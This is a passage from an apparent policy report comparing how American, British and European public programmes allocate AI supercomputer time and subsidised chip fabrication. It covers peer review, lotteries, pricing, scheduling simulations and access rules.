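| Device | Who gains most | How near the leading edge |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery for free places | Beginners, students and hobbyists | 130 nm |
| Subsidised shared run | Research groups with a grant and a small design | 7 nm |
| Open-access duty on a pilot line | Researchers and firms testing new processes | Design kits for 2 nm and 1.4 nm, but no finished processors yet |
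| Open-foundry status | The foundry's owner, and customers with sizeable orders | Whatever the subsidised fab makes |
| Priority order in a crisis | Critical sectors and their suppliers | Whatever the subsidised fab makes |

For a team that needs a working AI chip, the subsidised shared run is the most useful option. The technology and the timetable already exist, and the obstacles are money and paperwork. A 9% discount would help much less, because the team still couldn't afford the rest of the price. A budget of $10 million a year would pay for a hundred prototypes at $100,000 each, the price Guthaus and colleagues give for the smallest design on an advanced process. That budget is less than 1% of what the EU set aside for its first four pilot lines. A funding body could use merit review to choose the projects and employ a few specialists to handle design kits and export checks for all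 of them.

Pilot lines help Europe develop processes and train engineers, and their access terms are a good model because they state who may apply and who pays less. But they can't replace commercial foundries, because a start-up that proves its chip on a pilot line or a shared run still needs a manufacturer to make it in volume. At the leading edge, that usually means waiting for capacity at TSMC.

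## Public AI computing in the United States

The US government gives researchers time on large computers through two main systems. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the National Science Foundation (NSF), connects researchers and teachers with machines, data and software from many owners. The Department of Energy runs its own supercomputers at national laboratories, including Frontier at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Aurora at Argonne, Illinois. Both systems choose users mainly by merit review, and a researcher who publishes the results normally pays nothing. The university team with the $400,000 grant could apply to either system for its 200,000 chip-hours.

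### A national pool of other people's machines

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) exists because many researchers have questions about AI that they can't study with their own university's computers. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot in January 2024. The first 35 projects, selected that May, used existing government-funded machines, with 27 on computers that NSF pays for and eight on Department of Energy systems. By NSF's count, more than 25 private and non-profit partners also contribute. *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026) names Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among them.

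Donated computing still takes work to use. NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center a separate grant to help research groups set up their projects on Nvidia's DGX Cloud, according to UC San Diego's *San Diego Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant to Enable AI Research*. Relying on donors keeps the government's costs down, but the donors decide what to offer and for how long, and they have an interest in getting researchers used to their products.

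The pilot took separate requests for research and for teaching. It later added small start-up projects so teams could try a machine before asking for more. Applicants had to be based in the United States, and start-up companies and small businesses also needed a federal grant. Research teams wrote a short proposal, and reviewers considered whether the project fitted the pilot's aims, needed the resources and could use them well.

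*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. NSF counts more than 800 research projects. Neither announcement gives the number of applicants refused or the amount of compute each project received, so the figures don't show how much of the demand NAIRR meets.

### From pilot to permanent service

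Kelley reports that the pilot was due to end in January 2026. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) invited bids to run a permanent operations centre. In September 2026 NSF announced that the San Diego Supercomputer Center at UC San Diego had won and would lead the centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center at UT Austin. They will build a single national portal for requests, coordinate the suppliers, train and support users, and take over the parts of the pilot worth keeping.

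NSF is paying $35 million over five years for this. The money covers the organisation and its services, so the computers must come from elsewhere. One source may be the State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, a $100 million programme that NSF announced in August 2026. It will fund partnerships among state and local governments, universities, companies and charities. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, $100 million would build about 2.6 megawatts of AI data centre, roughly 1/400 of the capacity of Amazon's site at New Carlisle. Partners' contributions should pay for more, but the hubs must also spend some of the money on training people.

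Another source is Nexus, a supercomputer at Georgia Tech built with $20 million from NSF. Georgia Tech (2026) says that at least 90% of Nexus's capacity will go to researchers across the country through ACCESS, an allocation service that NSF already funds. ACCESS requires more paperwork for larger requests. Its smallest class, Explore, needs little more than a short project description, while its largest, Maximize, needs a full proposal that a panel reviews. This lets reviewers focus on the requests where a mistake would waste the most compute.

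NAIRR's legal basis is thin. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 required a task force to plan the resource, and in January 2023 the task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years. The operations centre and the hubs together come to about 5% of that. President Biden ordered the pilot in October 2023 through an executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The pilot continued because NSF can support research computing under its general powers. The CREATE AI Act, a bill first introduced in 2023, would write NAIRR into law. Without such a law, NAIRR depends on NSF's yearly budget and a five-year award. This arrangement is more secure than it sounds while both parties support the idea, but the commerce secretary closed Natcast, a chip research body with far more funding, at two weeks' notice.

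### Does a lack of compute hold academics back?

The case for spending more on NAIRR rests on the claim that academics can't do important research because companies have nearly all the compute. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) supports this claim. It found that academic-only teams had become rarer in the fields that use the most compute, especially research on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. It also found that academics had turned to studying models that companies had already trained and released. The paper's main concern is that fewer independent people will be able to check how influential models work.

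The trend doesn't prove that compute caused the change. Companies also pay far higher salaries and hold data that universities lack, and an academic who moves to a company disappears from the academic count.

Musser, Gelles and colleagues (2023) surveyed more than 400 AI researchers for *"The Main Resource is the Human"*. More respondents named a shortage of talented people than a shortage of compute as their main constraint, and those most worried about compute already used a lot of it. This is good evidence that compute was not the main problem for most AI researchers at the time. But people tend to choose projects they have the compute for, and someone who gave up on training large models years ago may no longer think of compute as a constraint.

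Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, tested what academics can do with the hardware they have. They surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions, and two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing power at three or less out of five. They then measured how long it would take to train existing models on typical university hardware. The developers of Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, had trained it on 64 chips in three days. The study found that four chips with better settings could do the same job in 18 days, which cuts the total from 192 chip-days to 72.

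So academics can train small models if they are patient, but larger ones can take impractically long. The university team's 200,000 chip-hours would take nearly six years on four chips.

The three studies' findings are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Most academics can do useful work with modest hardware, but a minority, including those who study how large models learn, can't do their work at all without a large allocation. A national resource that gave everyone a small equal share would therefore provide too little to the researchers with the strongest claim to it. All three studies predate the widespread use of AI agents in research. These agents also need compute, so the studies may understate the current shortage.

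### How the Energy Department divides its supercomputers

The Department of Energy's largest open machines are built for large allocations of computing time. The computing centres at Oak Ridge and Argonne allocate this time mainly through three programmes. INCITE (2024) compares the programmes' terms. INCITE stands for Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment.

| Programme | Share of time | Who decides | What it is for |
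|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | Up to 60% | Managers of the two centres, after outside peer review | High-impact research that needs a machine this large |
| ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC) | 30% | The department's Office of Science, after peer review | High-risk research that serves the department's mission |
| Director's Discretionary | 10% | Each centre's management, at any time of year | Tests, preparation for larger requests and the centre's own priorities |

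INCITE is much more open than NAIRR. Researchers from any country can apply, and so can companies, and their work doesn't have to relate to energy. But the project has to be very large. INCITE expects most applicants to show that they can use at least 20% of a machine at once. Frontier has 9,856 nodes, each with four AMD processors, so 20% is nearly 2,000 nodes. A typical award on Frontier or Aurora is between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours (a node-hour is one node used for one hour).

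A Frontier node has about one and a half times the peak speed of an H100 on 16-bit numbers, so the university team's 200,000 H100-hours come to about 130,000 node-hours. That is too small for INCITE, which supports work that researchers can't do anywhere else, because a machine with thousands of fast-linked processors is wasted on jobs that a smaller one could run. It is also far more than the thousands of node-hours that a director can grant at their discretion. ALCC might take the project, because running AI on less electricity is close to the department's mission. Otherwise the team would have to try NAIRR or ACCESS.

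### Two reviews of every proposal

Two sets of reviewers examine each INCITE proposal, which explains the project in up to 15 pages. Panels of outside scientists judge the importance of the research, the method, the team and whether the requested computing time is reasonable. Each proposal has one main reviewer and two others, and the panel then meets to rate and rank all the proposals in its field. A separate panel on data and AI may also assess a proposal that depends heavily on either.

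Meanwhile, specialists from both computing centres check that the software is ready, mainly by looking at benchmarks of how its speed changes as it uses more nodes. Ideally, a program runs twice as fast on twice as many nodes; if it hardly speeds up, most of the extra processors are sitting idle. A committee of the centres' managers then starts from the scientific ranking, uses the technical reports to see which of the top projects are ready, and often grants fewer hours than requested.

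Applicants do best if they have already run their software on the machine they want. The centres give out discretionary time for this testing and advise applicants to ask for it at least two months before the deadline. Without it, applicants could face the same problem that Guthaus and colleagues described for chip designers, who had to commit to a tape-out before they could see the design kit.

The procedure is slow. New proposals for 2027 were due on 15 June 2026, and awards start seven and a half months later, on 1 February 2027. A team that had its idea in July 2026 would have to wait for the next call and, if the calendar stays the same, would start work in February 2028. That delay of about 19 months is most of a leading AI chip's useful life in research.

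### More good proposals than hours

For the 2026 awards, researchers requested about twice as much computing time as INCITE had available (Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar, 2026, *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar*).

| Machine | Node-hours requested | Node-hours awarded | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 82 million | 37 million | 2.2 |
| Aurora | 53 million | 29.3 million | 1.8 |
| Polaris | 6.9 million | 2.45 million | 2.8 |

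Polaris, a smaller machine at Argonne, has since left the programme. INCITE awarded computing time to 75 of 142 proposals. It approved 19 of 20 requests to continue existing projects for another year, and 46% of new proposals. That is a higher rate for new proposals than in the past, when INCITE says it accepted only a quarter to a third.

Reviewers judged 88% of the proposals, about 125, good enough to deserve computing time, but some 50 of those got none. Peer review is good at weeding out weak proposals, but these panels spent much of their effort ranking good ones against each other, often across very different fields of science. Another panel could easily have made different choices.

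INCITE reserves 10% of its time for researchers who are less than ten years past their doctorate and haven't led an INCITE project. This brings in some newcomers but doesn't put them on equal terms with experienced teams. In the 2026 round, newcomers received 16% of the time, but only 13 of the 37 applicants (35%) succeeded, even though reviewers rated 33 of the proposals as worthy of support.

### Free if the user publishes

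The Department of Energy's general policy is to charge outsiders the full cost of what they use (eCFR, *§ 1009.3 Policy*), but it makes an exception for its user facilities, which it builds for outside researchers. In a talk, *Aurora Experiences and ALCF Update*, Martin (2025) said users can "pay" either by publishing significant results or by covering the costs, which lets them keep everything private.

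The Department of Energy's order *Pricing of Departmental Materials and Services* (2026), which took effect in August, sets the current rules. Facilities don't charge for access for non-proprietary research, meaning research whose results the user is willing to publish, but they may bill for extra costs that a particular project causes. Across the department's facilities, classified research can count as non-proprietary if the user could publish it in a classified journal, although INCITE doesn't allow classified data on its machines.

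Research is proprietary if the user wants to keep the results private, and the user then pays the full cost. Confidential inputs alone don't make a project proprietary, so a drug company can run its own confidential software on Aurora for free if it publishes its findings.

Full cost includes the direct cost of the work, a share of the laboratory's overheads, and a federal administrative charge, currently 1% of the first two combined. Large companies and foreign users pay this charge, but American small businesses, universities and non-profits don't. The charge is supposed to cover depreciation and interest as well as federal overheads, and the order forbids the laboratory to charge for those separately. If the government bought a supercomputer outright, the "full" cost could therefore leave out much of its purchase price, which is a large part of the expense of AI computing.

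Under a special rule, a new facility may also charge its first users as if it were already running at its planned capacity. For example, a machine that costs $50 million a year to run and should eventually supply 25 million node-hours a year would cost $2 per node-hour at that capacity. If it supplies only 5 million in its first year, the actual cost is $10 per node-hour, but the facility may still charge $2.

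The order doesn't set an hourly rate for computing. Under a model agreement from NERSC, another of the department's computing centres, the centre sets its rates at the start of each fiscal year, may revise them during the year, and doesn't begin work until the user has paid.

The INCITE figures allow a rough estimate. Berrill and colleagues value the average project's award at several million dollars, and the average 2026 project received about 917,000 node-hours. If "several million" means $3 million to $5 million, a node-hour is worth between about $3.30 and $5.50. The university team's 130,000 node-hours would then cost

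130,000 × $3.30 ≈ $430,000 to 130,000 × $5.50 ≈ $715,000.

The team pays nothing if it publishes, but keeping its results secret to start a company would cost more than its whole grant. The estimated bill is also well above the $165,000 that the same computing might cost the owner of a new commercial site, partly because Frontier's chips date from 2021 and do less work per dollar. A company that needs secrecy and has cash may be better off renting newer chips.

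Paying for proprietary use doesn't give a project priority, since it goes through the same peer review as the rest. OLCF (2026), the Oak Ridge centre, lists awards to companies, such as 1.1 million node-hours on Frontier for the fusion company Type One Energy and 1.3 million on Aurora for Qubit Pharmaceuticals. At the rates above, Type One's award is worth about $3.6 million to $6 million. NSF's system, ACCESS, is stricter. It accepts American companies only if they are prepared to publish, and doesn't support proprietary work even for a fee.

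The publication rule makes sense for basic science because taxpayers, who have already paid for the machine, get the results. Charging universities would mostly move public money between agencies and add accounting work. The case is weaker for companies, which can publish their results but keep the software, the data and the experience of running both at a scale their competitors can't afford. Because computing time is free, users also have no financial reason to ask for less, so reviewers alone have to limit demand.

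### What the Genesis Mission changes for companies

President Trump started the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. It aims to speed up science by combining AI with the computers and data of the Energy Department's laboratories. The order directed the department to work out standard terms for partnerships with companies, including who owns inventions and how to protect trade secrets.

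Little has changed so far for companies that only want machine time. INCITE's guidance for 2027 and the August pricing order both keep the existing choice between publishing results and paying for time. The Genesis Mission's research awards have gone mostly to public bodies and universities. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) reported nearly 300 projects across all 50 states. TechNews' *美國能源部 Genesis Mission 首批獲選 278 項計畫出爐，AI 加速能源與國安科研突破* (2026) gives the number as 278, of which national laboratories lead 87 and universities lead 168. Companies and all other organizations therefore lead at most 23, though companies can also join projects led by others. The total had reached 297 by October, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*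 (2026).

The bigger change is for companies that help to build the machines. In October 2025, shortly before the mission began, the department announced two new AMD-based computers for Oak Ridge, Lux and Discovery. Reuters reported that the companies would provide the capital and the machines, which the department would host, and that the two sides would share the computing power. A company that invests this way gets computing time without having to persuade a panel that its research is important. This arrangement may give the public a new machine years earlier, but a negotiated contract then determines how much of it outside researchers can use. INCITE's 60% share applies only to the time that the centre has to allocate.

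### Security checks, reasons and appeals

Nationality doesn't disqualify anyone from INCITE, so the university team's two foreign students could take part, but they would face more checks than the other four members. Department of Energy laboratories must review foreign nationals before giving them access, including remote access to computers, and the review can be slow. The department must also approve every project that the committee selects.

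OLCF says that account holders at Oak Ridge must reapply each year and log in with one-time passwords, and that it disables accounts left unused for six months. Under OLCF's *Industry PI Agreement*, the leader of a company's project must certify that they have reviewed the export-control requirements, and must identify any proprietary or sensitive information. INCITE bans some data from its machines, including information that could identify someone, classified material and information about developing weapons of mass destruction.

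Many of INCITE's reviewers are foreign or work abroad, so a proposal can't contain export-controlled or proprietary information unless the applicant makes special arrangements first. The team would have to explain in its application why its chip is promising without revealing anything from the foundry's process design kit.

INCITE gives refused applicants far more explanation than TSMC gives refused customers. It publishes the questions its reviewers answer and sends each applicant the two technical reports and at least three reports from the scientific panel. Applicants can read the reviewers' criticisms, but they can't tell how close the decision was because INCITE withholds the ratings and rankings.

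Applicants can also appeal to INCITE over a procedural or clerical mistake, but not over the panel's scientific judgement. This limit is reasonable, since otherwise most of the 50 worthwhile projects that missed out would have a case. Sending appeals to the programme's manager or the centres' directors is less defensible, because they also sit on the committee that made the decision. INCITE gives out all its time at once, so an applicant who wins an appeal has to wait until some becomes available.

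INCITE's appeals policy covers decisions about awards. It doesn't mention cases where a project wins time but a laboratory refuses an account to someone on the team. If that happened to one of the foreign students, the team would still have its node-hours, but the student would have no right under the policy to learn the reason for the refusal or challenge it.

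## Public AI supercomputers in Britain and the European Union

Britain and the European Union also give researchers free computing time on public AI supercomputers, and they decide much faster than INCITE, whose applicants wait seven and a half months. In Britain's main call of 2026, projects could start 38 days after applications closed. The EU aims to answer some small companies within days. Both are faster partly because their reviews are lighter, and Britain also saves time by drawing lots among good applications.

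### Britain's machines and access routes

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) opened in July 2025 with two machines. According to *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, the official guide, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, whose graphics processors (GPUs) are from the same generation as the H100. Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel GPUs. According to *Expression of interest AIRR heterogeneous supercomputer host site selection*, the government has also paid for a third machine, Zenith, at Cambridge and plans a cloud service.

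The UK government has promised more than £1 billion to make the AI Research Resource (AIRR) twenty times larger by 2030. AIRR needs new machines even to keep its place in the world ranking of supercomputers. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that in the year to November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in that ranking and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th.

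UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, handles most applications. UKRI and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) jointly made the final decisions on the largest recent call.

| Route | Open to | Most a project can get | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | First-time users from any UK organisation | 10,000 GPU-hours over 3 months | No closing date |
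| Rapid Access | UK-registered small and medium-sized companies | 20,000 GPU-hours over 3 months | No closing date |
| Innovator | Larger research teams and partnerships | 150,000 GPU-hours over 6 months | Closed in January 2026 |
| AI open access | Universities, companies and public bodies | 1.4 million GPU-hours over 6 or 12 months | Closed in July 2026 |
| Cloud pilot | Small and medium-sized companies | £400,000 of cloud credits | Closed in July 2026 |

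All AIRR projects must take place in Britain and aim to benefit it. A British team with the same plans as the hypothetical university team could test its software through Gateway and then ask for its 200,000 hours in an open call. Testing first would be wise, because reviewers in the 2026 call considered whether applicants had used GPUs before and could show that they now needed more. An academic project also needed a leader with the rank of lecturer or equivalent, so a doctoral student could not apply alone.

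The rules in *AI open access call* set a budget of up to 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI. If all its chips ran all year, the machine could supply

5,448 × 8,760 ≈ 47.7 million GPU-hours,

so the call offered about a sixth of its yearly capacity. That would cover 160 projects of the minimum size, 50,000 hours, but only five of the maximum size. The call favoured six fields, including fusion energy, medical research and AI for scientific discovery. The team's low-power chip doesn't fit any of them neatly, though the last field included new algorithms and software tools.

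UKRI and BIST may pause a project that has won computing hours to make room for high-priority work or an urgent national need. They promise only to give as much notice as possible and to help with rescheduling.

### Applicants who review one another

For the open access call, UKRI used distributed peer review instead of recruiting a panel, so everyone who applied also had to review other applications. *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* sets out the procedure. Each applicant gets up to five proposals and three or four weeks to read them. Applicants rate each proposal from one to five stars and write at least 250 words of comments, which UKRI passes on unedited. UKRI rejects the application of anyone who misses the deadline or gives consistently poor scores without good reason.

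Applicants who score each other's proposals might mark down their competitors. UKRI guards against this by dividing applicants into pools, each with its own share of the budget, so that nobody's scores can affect the ranking of their own proposal. This removes the direct reward for unfair marking, but applicants still have to show unpublished ideas to people who may work in the same field.

UKRI then sorts the applications into three tiers. It allocates hours to the top tier first and gives what remains to the middle tier, and it can draw lots within either. For example, if a pool has 4 million hours and the top-tier applications ask for 2.5 million, they all succeed and 1.5 million hours remain. If the middle tier has 30 applications for 100,000 hours each, 15 can succeed, and drawing lots would give each an even chance.

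A draw saves most of the effort that INCITE's panels spend on ranking good proposals against each other, and more accurately reflects how little separates those near the cutoff. Panels are better for choosing between very large projects, because a single draw could then determine who gets a third of the pool's hours.

### Help for small companies

AIRR charges nothing for machine time, but British subsidy law requires companies to contribute their own resources. For feasibility studies and industrial research in the open access call, compute could make up at most 70% of a small company's eligible project costs. For experimental development, which is closer to a finished product, the limit was 45%. Medium-sized companies had limits of 60% and 35%.

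Suppose a small company receives machine time worth £140,000. For industrial research, the whole project must cost at least

£140,000 ÷ 0.70 = £200,000,

so the company has to cover £60,000 itself, for example by paying its engineers. For experimental development the total rises to about £311,000 and the company's part to £171,000. "Free" compute is therefore of little use to a start-up that has no other money. Academic organisations don't have to match the award at all.

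The cloud pilot was simpler, but *Cloud access call* shows that companies had only a week to apply, starting on 17 July 2026. BIST aimed to choose about 20 projects, worth up to £8 million in total, by scoring their national benefit, likely impact, the difference that public support would make, and the team's ability to deliver. If far too many companies applied, BIST would filter them on national benefit and ability to deliver, then hold a ballot. Companies not drawn in the ballot would go on a reserve list.

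Winners could also get help from software engineers at the Hartree Centre, a public computing laboratory. For a company that has never run a large training job, this help may matter as much as the credits. BIST gave applicants no individual feedback, whereas all applicants to the open access call were due to receive reviewers' comments. Neither call's guidance provides for an appeal.

Start-ups can also get compute through Sovereign AI, a government-backed venture fund that invests in technology companies. Its first compute offer, *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), was instead for researchers with short projects. In 2026 small companies could apply to Sovereign AI or to the open access call, but UKRI would not consider any applicant through both.

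Combining investment with compute makes sense for a start-up that needs both, but it creates a conflict of interest, because a fund that owns part of one company gains if that company gets machine time and its rival doesn't. Published criteria and written reasons for allocation decisions therefore matter more than in an ordinary research call.

### The first evaluation

BIST published an evaluation of AIRR's set-up and early operation in November 2026. The consultancy London Economics carried it out under a £265,224 contract, according to BidStats' *Monitoring and Evaluation of the AI Research Resource*. Salmon reports that the consultants called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" by the standards of government infrastructure.

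Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. In a survey, the vast majority of users thought the benefits outweighed the time and resources needed to get access. About two-fifths of users said AIRR had led to new innovations, products or services. The consultants also found that AIRR had improved the skills of the people who run the machines and made it easier for universities and companies to work together.

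These answers are encouraging but don't show how much AIRR added. People who have received free computing time have good reason to praise it, and some would have found another machine. Comparing them with applicants who narrowly missed out would give much stronger evidence. Britain's lotteries make that comparison possible, since only chance separates winners from losers within a tier. BIST already expects unsuccessful applicants to the cloud pilot to take part in its evaluation.

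A companion report puts the return on Britain's public AI computing at six pounds for every pound spent. Such estimates depend heavily on method. An earlier evaluation of British research supercomputers gave a range of 6.5 to 19.5 pounds.

AIRR had enough capacity for its users during the period London Economics studied, but the firm warned that demand was already starting to look constrained by capacity, especially as Sovereign AI gave more hours to start-ups. The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee has since opened an inquiry into British computing capacity, covering electricity costs, grid connections and access, according to Business Quarter's *Lords examine UK's AI computing capacity* (2026).

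### A demand forecast that doesn't add up

The consultancy Technopolis produced a separate forecast of demand for BIST. As Salmon reports it, Britain now needs 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year and will need 1.1 trillion by 2031. National facilities supposedly meet about 15% of present demand.

The unit can't be right, because 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year would require 3.8 to 4.6 million H100s running without a break, five or six times the capacity of Meta's Prometheus site. The 15% from national facilities would be 5 to 6 billion hours, more than a hundred times what Isambard-AI can supply.

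Changing the published figures from billions of hours to millions doesn't solve the problem. Total British demand would then be 33 to 40 million hours, less than the capacity of Isambard-AI alone, and the national facilities' share would be smaller than the 8 million hours in the open access call. The published figures may measure something other than hours on one chip, or mix different kinds of use.

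The growth rate is less affected, because an error in the unit cancels out if it applies to both years. Demand would rise 28- to 33-fold by 2031, compared with a planned 20-fold increase in AIRR by 2030. That estimate still depends on how well people can predict their own needs, because *UK High-Performance Computing for AI*, by Technopolis & London Economics, used a questionnaire about users' current use and expected growth. Technopolis notes that users of national facilities were probably overrepresented. A planner could reasonably conclude that a 20-fold expansion won't end the shortage, but shouldn't use the totals to decide how many chips to buy.

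### Reserved time and useful time

Better use of existing machines would also relieve the shortage. Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *FAIR-Compute*, studied how British computing centres divide their time and found that nobody can say how much of it produces useful work. Computing centres record occupancy, the resources that a job reserves. They rarely record utilisation, the resources that actually do useful computation. The study's proposed measure of efficiency is

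efficiency = utilisation ÷ occupancy.

Zachariadis and colleagues argue that charging projects for occupancy rewards them for asking for too much. That depends on a service's other rules. DiRAC, a British computing service for physicists and astronomers, gives projects free credits that expire every quarter. It reviews small projects that use less than 50% of their credits and large ones that use less than 80%.

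Take a small project with 10,000 GPU-hours for the quarter under rules like these. Its program can keep four GPUs busy for 1,000 hours.

| | Reserves four GPUs | Reserves eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hours charged (occupancy) | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Hours of useful work (utilisation) | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Efficiency | 100% | 50% |
| Share of credits used | 40% | 80% |
| Result | Review for under-use | No review |

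The careful project has to explain its unspent credits, while the wasteful one has a good case for the same allocation next time, even though it kept 4,000 GPU-hours from other users. If the wasteful project had to pay cash, at say $1 an hour, its four idle GPUs would cost it $4,000 and it would have a reason to release them. The problem arises when a system charges for reserved hours, gives projects free credits that expire, and penalizes them for leaving credits unspent.

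Users also pad the running time they request. When someone submits a job, they state a maximum time, and many systems stop the job if it runs longer. Suppose a user who requests 12 hours will wait 3 hours in the queue, with a 10% chance that the job runs over and the system stops it. The user would then lose 12 hours of work and wait another 4 hours to run it again with a longer limit. The expected delay is

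3 + 0.10 × (12 + 4) = 4.6 hours.

A request for 20 hours means a 4-hour wait and almost no risk, so padding is the sensible choice. Padding makes the queue harder to plan, because the scheduler (the software that decides which job runs next) has to reserve 20 hours for a job that will probably need less.

Zachariadis and colleagues describe the user's choice with the formula V − κW − h, where V is the value of the finished job, W is the hours it waits, κ is the value lost per hour of waiting, and h is any penalty for a bad estimate. If a centre has no penalty, h is zero, and a user who asks for more than the job needs faces only some extra waiting. They recommend small penalties, open to appeal, for users who repeatedly ask for too much, with a grace period for beginners who can't yet estimate their needs.

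### Seven organisations, ten answers and no British data

Between February and June 2026 the study's researchers interviewed people at seven organisations, including DiRAC, the environmental-data facility JASMIN, Edinburgh's supercomputing centre and the government department then responsible for AIRR. Their 16-question survey drew ten responses. Six came from administrators, facility managers and research software engineers, and four from funders, policy staff and other institutional representatives, so the survey provides little evidence of ordinary users' own views. The respondents reported persistent padding, but neither the survey nor the interviews measured its size.

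The interviewees thought the review of applications, more than the hardware, kept their systems from serving more people. They described reviews that took about 60 to 100 person-hours. DiRAC assesses about 67 applications a round and judges each one's science and computing plan separately. The study therefore recommends a quick route for small requests, at a cost of about £30,000 a year.

Distributed peer review saves the funder time and gets it a quick answer, but it probably doesn't reduce the total work, because applicants do the reviewing instead. If 100 applicants each write five reviews and spend two hours on each, they spend 1,000 hours in total.

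The researchers also asked for anonymised records of real jobs so they could test different scheduling rules. No British centre could release any on workable terms during the project, because of privacy, administration and the effort involved, so the researchers used public records from Anvil, a university supercomputer in Indiana. Anvil's jobs filled only about 25% of the simulated machine whichever rule was applied, which was too little for a good test. The researchers therefore generated artificial workloads with similar jobs and much longer queues.

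### What the simulations found

The first simulation treated the scheduler's settings as policy choices. Common scheduling software scores each waiting job by a weighted sum of factors such as its age, its size and its owner's recent use of the machine. The researchers found no set of weights that was best on every measure. One set kept the machine 87.4% busy with an average wait of 380 minutes, and another kept it 87.1% busy with an average wait of 342 minutes.

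A separate search that aimed only to shorten waits found nothing better than 966 minutes, supposedly on the same kind of workload, although it should have done at least as well on waits as a search with several goals. Either the workloads differed or the search stopped too early, so the two sets of numbers shouldn't be compared.

The second simulation compared simple rules with a benchmark schedule computed with full advance knowledge of every job, which no real scheduler has. Slowdown is the time from submission to completion divided by the job's running time, so a slowdown of 1 means the job did not wait.

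| Rule | Average wait | Average slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 112.7 minutes | 4.11 |
| Priority by job size | 81.1 minutes | 1.86 |
| Tuned weights | 82.8 minutes | 2.05 |
| Benchmark with full knowledge | 83.5 minutes | 1.76 |

Two of the simple rules produced shorter average waits than the benchmark. This is possible because the benchmark minimised a weighted measure of delay instead of the plain average, and the solver didn't always find the best schedule. The advice to tune the present software before buying something more sophisticated looks sound. An operator can also explain a simple rule to a user who complains.

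The third simulation concerned information that only users have. Shortening a fifth of the jobs cut the average wait across all jobs from 222 to 195 minutes, but some unchanged jobs waited longer because the queue was reordered. This shows that one user's job affects how long others wait. Because the simulation changed how long jobs ran and not just what users asked for, it doesn't directly test padding.

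The researchers also gave 500 jobs deadlines and scientific values. The benchmark finished all of them on time. Ordinary scheduling rules had shorter average waits and kept the machine busier, but they finished only about 340 jobs on time and kept about two-thirds of the total value. A machine can therefore stay busy with work that finishes too late to be useful. But a scheduler can't easily use this finding, because users who know that urgent jobs get priority will all claim that theirs are urgent.

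The last simulation modelled federation, in which separately run centres send jobs to one another. Britain is moving towards federation. With one busy system and one quiet one, sending each job wherever it would finish first cut the average wait from 127.8 minutes to 4.0, but it also moved 5,974 jobs from the quiet system to the busy one. A rule that protected the receiving system reduced those transfers to 1,748 and raised the average wait to 9.0 minutes.

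Zachariadis and colleagues prefer coordinated rules because unrestricted transfers might harm a receiving centre's own users, but acknowledge that they didn't measure this. Their full results contain a better argument for such rules. A rule that moved a job only if it would save enough time achieved an average wait of 4.7 minutes with the same 1,748 transfers to the busy system. In another scenario, with two busy systems and GPUs on only one, this rule cut the average wait to 1.0 minute, compared with 1.3 for unrestricted transfers. Centres may be able to avoid most of the unnecessary traffic while adding almost no waiting time.

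These figures come from single simulated runs, so another sample of jobs could change the exact numbers. Real job records would settle much of the uncertainty, so the study's first recommendation is a common standard for collecting them, which would cost about £140,000. With one year of the quick route included, all eight recommendations would cost roughly £860,000, less than a thousandth of the money promised for AIRR's expansion.

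### The EU's AI Factories

The EU buys its supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a partnership of the EU, national governments and private members. By October 2025 EuroHPC had chosen 19 AI Factories, which combine an AI supercomputer with staff who help companies and researchers use it.

EuroHPC set up three routes for companies in 2025:

- Playground access gives beginners a small amount of time, with a decision in about two working days.
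- Fast Lane access gives more experienced users up to 50,000 GPU-hours, with a decision in about four working days.
- Large Scale access is for bigger requests. Experts evaluate them after regular cut-off dates, and the decision should take about ten working days.

Academic researchers apply through a separate, peer-reviewed route. The university team, if it were European, might therefore get its 200,000 hours faster by forming a company than by applying as a research group. This is an odd incentive, but the company routes are meant to serve start-ups that can't wait for an annual competition because they have only a few months of money left.

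*Allocating Access to Quantum Computing* (Lane, Mittal and Torres-Knoop, 2026) summarises the basic terms of access set by the EuroHPC Regulation of 2021. Public and private users in the EU can use the EU's share of a machine for free if they do research and publish under open-science principles. Large companies generally qualify only if an EU research or digital programme already supports them, while small and medium-sized companies can apply however they are funded. Users outside Europe must be covered by an international agreement or have a project that benefits the EU.

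EuroHPC may also sell up to 20% of the EU's share of computing time for commercial use, which is at most 10% of the total on a machine where the EU holds half the time. Paying users don't have to go through peer review, whereas INCITE users who pay to keep their work secret still do. The European rule is better for companies that need computing time quickly. The cap keeps commercial use from crowding out research, much like the 20% limit on commercial work at the WBG chip pilot line.

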